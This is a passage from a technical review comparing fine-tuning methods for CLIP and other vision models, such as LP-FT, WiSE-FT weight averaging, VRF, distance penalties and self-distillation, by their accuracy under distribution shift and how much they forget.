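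The two-axis example from the linear theory suggests why a faster head helps. If the head learns ten times as fast as the backbone, v²/10 − b₁² stays constant instead of v² − b₁². Training from v = 0 then ends at v ≈ 0.72, and the prediction on the unseen axis is 0.43, compared with 0.36 for ordinary fine-tuning and a correct value of 0.45. A distance penalty would eventually reach the correct value in this example, because only the pretrained features fit the data with zero penalty. In a real network the pretrained features never fit perfectly, so training with the penalty has to balance accuracy on the new task against staying close to them.

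This result comes from one dataset, whose frozen features already suited the task, since linear probing came within half a point of LP-FT on OOD data. The order was reversed in Boursier and Flammarion's simulation, where pretraining had missed a feature. There, both a much lower learning rate for the backbone and a distance penalty distorted the features less than LP-FT did.

### Starting from a text-derived head

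CLIP can classify images without a trained head because it learned to match pictures with captions. For each class, CLIP's text encoder turns a sentence containing the class name, such as "a photo of a dog", into a vector that becomes that class's row of weights in the head. The score for a class is the cosine similarity between its vector and the image's features. With this head, CLIP ViT-B/16 gets 68.3% on ImageNet without fine-tuning. Researchers call such a model "zero-shot" because it has seen no labelled examples of the task. Kumar and colleagues suggested starting fine-tuning from this head instead of a probed one, and Wortsman and colleagues did so in work published at about the same time.

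A good starting head does not seem to be enough to preserve accuracy under distribution shift. In *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) followed Wortsman and colleagues' recipe for full fine-tuning, so their runs probably began from the text-derived head. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised ID accuracy to 81.3% but lowered average accuracy from 58.4% to 53.7% over five shifted test sets: the four ImageNet variants used by Kumar and colleagues, and ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. LP-FT did slightly better, with 81.5% ID accuracy and an average of 55.5% on the shifted sets.

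The text-derived head also works only if CLIP can match images to the class names. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) tested it on the tissue slides of Camelyon17 with the class names "normal" and "tumor". Accuracy was about chance, at 50.5% on familiar hospitals and 51.6% on new ones.

Even so, fine-tuning from this head beat LP-FT on Camelyon17. OOD accuracy was 2.9 points higher with all the training data and 16.1 points higher with 15,000 images per class. The head performs at chance, so the direction of its weights can't explain the gain. Their magnitude might, because Singh and colleagues multiplied the weights by CLIP's temperature setting, and Tomihari and Sato found that features usually change less under a head with larger weights, even random ones. This is a guess, since nobody has measured the change in features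 here.

### Averaging weights after training

Wortsman and colleagues' method, WiSE-FT, leaves training alone and averages the weights of the fine-tuned network with those of the untouched one:

θ = α θ_ft + (1 − α) θ_zs.

θ_ft and θ_zs are the fine-tuned and zero-shot weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Both networks need a head for the same classes, and the text encoder supplies the zero-shot network's head. The method requires no extra training and produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original.

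Zhu and colleagues applied averaging to networks trained with and without LP-FT, choosing α on ID validation data.

| Method (CLIP ViT-B/16) | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| FT | 81.3 | 53.7 |
| LP-FT | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| FT, weights averaged | 82.5 | 60.6 |
| LP-FT, weights averaged | 82.4 | 61.2 |
| FT, VRF | 82.3 | 61.8 |
| LP-FT, VRF | 82.1 | 62.4 |

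Averaging raised the mean OOD accuracy of full fine-tuning by 6.9 points, almost four times LP-FT's gain, and also raised ID accuracy. The averaged network can beat both of its source networks. On Entity-30, CLIP without fine-tuning and the fully fine-tuned network both scored 68.2% on OOD data, while the averaged network scored 71.9%.

Choosing α is harder with only ID data. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, α = 0.5 gave the best ID accuracy and α = 0.3 the best OOD accuracy. Their own method, variance reduction fine-tuning (VRF), sets a separate weight for each test image:

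1. Find the training images that the fine-tuned network gets right and untouched CLIP gets wrong, and store their features.
2. For a test image, measure the distance d from its features to the k-th nearest stored example.
3. Average the two networks' predicted probabilities, giving the fine-tuned network a weight of ω = σ(−(d − a)/b), where σ is the sigmoid function.

With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, an image at distance 0.9 gets ω = 0.73 and one at distance 2 gets ω = 0.30. So VRF relies mostly on the fine-tuned model where that model is known to correct CLIP's mistakes, and mostly on CLIP elsewhere. It scored 1.2 points higher than weight averaging on the five shifts, but it must run both networks for every prediction.

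Averaging lowers accuracy if CLIP doesn't recognise the classes. On Camelyon17, Singh and colleagues got 94.3% OOD accuracy from the fine-tuned network alone, but 70.6% from averaging it equally with zero-shot CLIP, which performed at chance. In this case the drop also showed up in ID validation accuracy, which fell from 99.5% to 75.7%.

### LP-FT as a baseline on ImageNet

Later papers often include LP-FT as a baseline, and its lead over full fine-tuning varies widely between them. The table collects four studies that fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, including *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) and *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each cell gives ID accuracy, then mean accuracy over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. Before fine-tuning, CLIP's mean over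 these four datasets is about 59.5.

| Study | FT | LP-FT | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 / 48.1 | 81.7 / about 60.5 | about 12 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 81.3 / 54.5 | 81.5 / 56.3 | 1.8 |
| Suzuki and colleagues | 81.3 / 55.3 | 81.7 / 60.9 | 5.6 |
| Asadollahzadeh and colleagues | 82.8 / 57.1 | 82.1 / 59.4 | 2.3 |

Much of the difference comes from the baseline. Full fine-tuning scored 6 to 9 points higher on OOD data in the later studies than in the original one, while LP-FT scored about the same or lower. The later studies used AdamW, and *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* found that this optimiser alone removed most of LP-FT's advantage on a CLIP ViT-B/16. LP-FT scores also vary within a single paper by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, which gives two sets of results on these four test sets, with means of 59.4 and 61.3.

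Newer methods do better than LP-FT. The next table shows Asadollahzadeh and colleagues' results on the same four test sets, averaged over three runs.

| Method | How it protects the pretrained model | ImageNet | Mean of four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | Distance penalty on the weights | 82.9 | 57.3 |
| LP-FT | Probes the head first | 82.1 | 59.4 |
| Self-distillation | Penalises changes in outputs on the training images | 82.1 | 59.6 |
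| FLYP | Keeps CLIP's original training objective, with class captions | 82.7 | 60.6 |
| Model Stock | Averages weights after training | 84.1 | 62.4 |
| ARF | FLYP, plus training on general captioned images | 82.7 | 62.6 |
| CaRot | FLYP, plus distillation from a moving average of the network | 83.2 | 64.0 |
| TRACER | Similar, with an average that keeps more of the early weights | 82.8 | 65.5 |

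*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) reports that WiSE-FT reaches 81.7% on ImageNet and a mean of 64.4% over four shifted versions, but these figures come from the original WiSE-FT paper and not from a new test. On these figures, WiSE-FT's simple averaging, which needs no extra training, comes within about a point of a method that takes 38% longer per epoch than plain fine-tuning.

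LP-FT falls further behind on the larger ViT-L/14, where it averaged 64.1% accuracy over five shifts, against 71.4% for FLYP and 75.3% for TRACER. Its confidence on OOD images was also off by 25 points on average, compared with 7 for TRACER, which fits the earlier evidence that LP-FT makes classifiers overconfident under shift. On a ResNet-50, LP-FT and TRACER differed by only 1.1 points in OOD accuracy.

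### Penalties on weights and on outputs

The distance penalty gained 2.3 points on Living-17 but only 0.2 on ImageNet (57.3 against 57.1 for full fine-tuning). Self-distillation, which penalises changes in the network's outputs rather than its weights, gained 2.5 points on ImageNet. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model in which the text encoder stays fixed, so there is no head to learn.

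Take one of the main directions in which the training images vary, and let s be the sum of their squared values along it. Let W₀ be the pretrained weights, W⋆ the weights that fit the new task best, and λ the strength of the penalty. After training, the weights along that direction are

(s W⋆ + λ W₀) / (s + λ) with a distance penalty,

(W⋆ + λ W₀) / (1 + λ) with self-distillation.

With λ = 1, the distance penalty keeps half of the pretrained weights in directions where s = 1 but only 1% where s = 99. Self-distillation keeps half in both cases. The distance penalty therefore protects the pretrained weights least in the directions that the training images cover best, which are probably also important for shifted images of the same classes.

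Like full fine-tuning, neither penalty changes the weights along directions missing from the training data. (Asadollahzadeh and colleagues' formula doesn't support their description of the distance penalty as blending all directions.) With a fixed head, CLIP's predictions along the missing directions don't change. The distortion in Kumar and colleagues' theory requires the head to change, so it can't arise in this model, and any loss of OOD accuracy must come from overwriting pretrained knowledge along directions that familiar and shifted images share.

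A small experiment by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues supports the ranking of the methods. They pretrained a network on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on digits whose colour nearly always indicated the label. Accuracy on the original digits fell by 37.9 points under full fine-tuning, 13.6 under the distance penalty and 1.8 under self-distillation.

### Forgetting classes outside the new task

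CLIP can classify images into almost any set of named classes, but fine-tuning on ImageNet may damage this ability. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet alone, then tested it on ten other datasets, including flowers, food, cars and satellite images.

| Method | Mean of five ImageNet shifts | Mean of ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| FT | 54.9 | 35.7 |
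| LP-FT | 60.3 | 51.0 |
| FLYP | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| ARF | 61.3 | 55.6 |
| DiVE | 63.2 | 63.7 |

LP-FT cut the loss on the other datasets from 30 points to 15, which is direct evidence that the schedule reduces forgetting. It did slightly better than FLYP on both measures. DiVE, Suzuki and colleagues' own method, kept nearly all of CLIP's ability. During fine-tuning it also processes general captioned images and penalises the network unless their features all shift by the same amount in the same direction, which preserves the distances between them. This requires extra data, and DiVE averaged 63.7% on the other datasets with 3 million captioned images but 55.2% with 8,000.

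Measurements of this forgetting conflict. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet with FLYP averaged 69.9% on eight other datasets, 5 points more than CLIP before fine-tuning. Suzuki and colleagues found a 16-point loss with the same method. The two papers use different test datasets, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

On natural shifts outside ImageNet, Suzuki and colleagues found little difference between LP-FT and full fine-tuning. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, LP-FT had an OOD score of 34.7 and full fine-tuning 35.0. On satellite images, where they measured accuracy in the worst region, LP-FT scored 40.4 and full fine-tuning 39.2. DiVE scored 37.2 on the wildlife photographs and 42.3 on the satellite images.

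### Severe losses with small training sets

None of the ImageNet studies above tests small training sets. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a network on each of eight ImageNet variants, such as sketches or cartoons, and tested it on the others. Their score is the average change in OOD accuracy from before to after fine-tuning. These are the results for a ViT-B/16 with three kinds of pretraining.

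| Method | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | CLIP (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 |
| LP | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |

LwF is a form of self-distillation, and EWC is a distance penalty that protects each weight in proportion to its Fisher information. LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by 1 to 3 points with each kind of pretraining. With CLIP, full fine-tuning lost 38 points, so LP-FT recovered little of the loss. Keeping the backbone frozen was the only method in the table that avoided a large loss with CLIP.

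LP-FT could do little in this design because Hwang and colleagues had already trained every network on ImageNet-1K, so each one started with a working head for the same classes. The losses with CLIP therefore can't come from a random head. They attribute the losses to the combination of very large pretraining sets and small fine-tuning sets. When they fine-tuned CLIP on only a few images per class from ImageNet itself, accuracy fell on both familiar and shifted images. A ResNet-50 CLIP model pretrained on 400 million images lost 24.1 points, while models pretrained on 12 million and 15 million images lost 7.1 and 2.6.

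The optimiser may be partly responsible for the losses. The benchmark used SGD with one learning rate for nearly every method, and SGD is known to damage the lowest layer of vision transformers pretrained with AdamW. But Hwang and colleagues still found losses on small subsets of ImageNet when they varied the learning rate and the length of training.

### Transferring robustness to corrupted images

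Fine-tuning can also erase robustness that someone trained into a network on purpose. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, trained networks to withstand 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise and blur, on a simple dataset. They then tried to carry this robustness over to a harder dataset using only clean images. LP, FT and LP-FT adapt the robust network itself. BIRD instead treats the robust network as a teacher. A student network that already knows the harder dataset trains on the loss

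α L_task + (1 − α)(1 − CKA),

where L_task is the ordinary classification loss and CKA is the similarity between the teacher's and the student's features. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on four kinds of corruption that were absent from the teacher's training, averaged over three network architectures.

| Method | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet |
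|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 52.6 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| LP | 17.3 | 7.7 | 21.1 |
| FT | 53.0 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| LP-FT | 50.5 | 19.6 | 24.0 |
| LwF | 54.9 | 22.3 | 24.6 |
| BIRD | 57.1 | 24.3 | 25.7 |

LP-FT beat full fine-tuning only in the last column, where a linear probe did about as well as full fine-tuning. Features learned from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were too narrow for the harder datasets, and there LP-FT did worse than using no transfer. The same pattern held for all three architectures. This agrees with the theory that probing first helps only when the pretrained features are good. It also suggests a quick check, since LP-FT is unlikely to help if linear probing scores far below full fine-tuning on the new task. BIRD had the best score in every column, but it needs a robust teacher and a second network.

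### Combining a schedule with other methods

For CLIP, newer methods have mostly replaced LP-FT. FLYP, ARF, CaRot and TRACER compare images with class captions throughout training, so they have no new head to probe. LP-FT can still be combined with weight averaging, but adds little. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, its lead over full fine-tuning shrank from 1.8 points to 0.6 after averaging. With VRF on the smaller ViT-B/32, the network trained without LP-FT was 0.2 points ahead.

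Backbones without a text encoder still need a new head, so the schedule is more useful for them, for example as the opening phases of *FACT*. Probing can also make weight averaging possible. Singh and colleagues took the MSN backbone, which was pretrained on images alone, and averaged the weights of the probed network with those of the network that LP-FT produced from it. With between 1 and 13 training images per class on ImageNet, this raised OOD accuracy by 2.2 to 2.9 points over LP-FT alone. With all the training data, averaging raised accuracy by 5.2 points on Camelyon17 but lowered it by 0.3 on ImageNet and 5.7 on wildlife photographs.

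Adding a distance penalty to the second stage of LP-FT also raised OOD scores for Saito and colleagues' ResNet-50 detector, as did freezing the embedding layer in the SGD experiments on CLIP.
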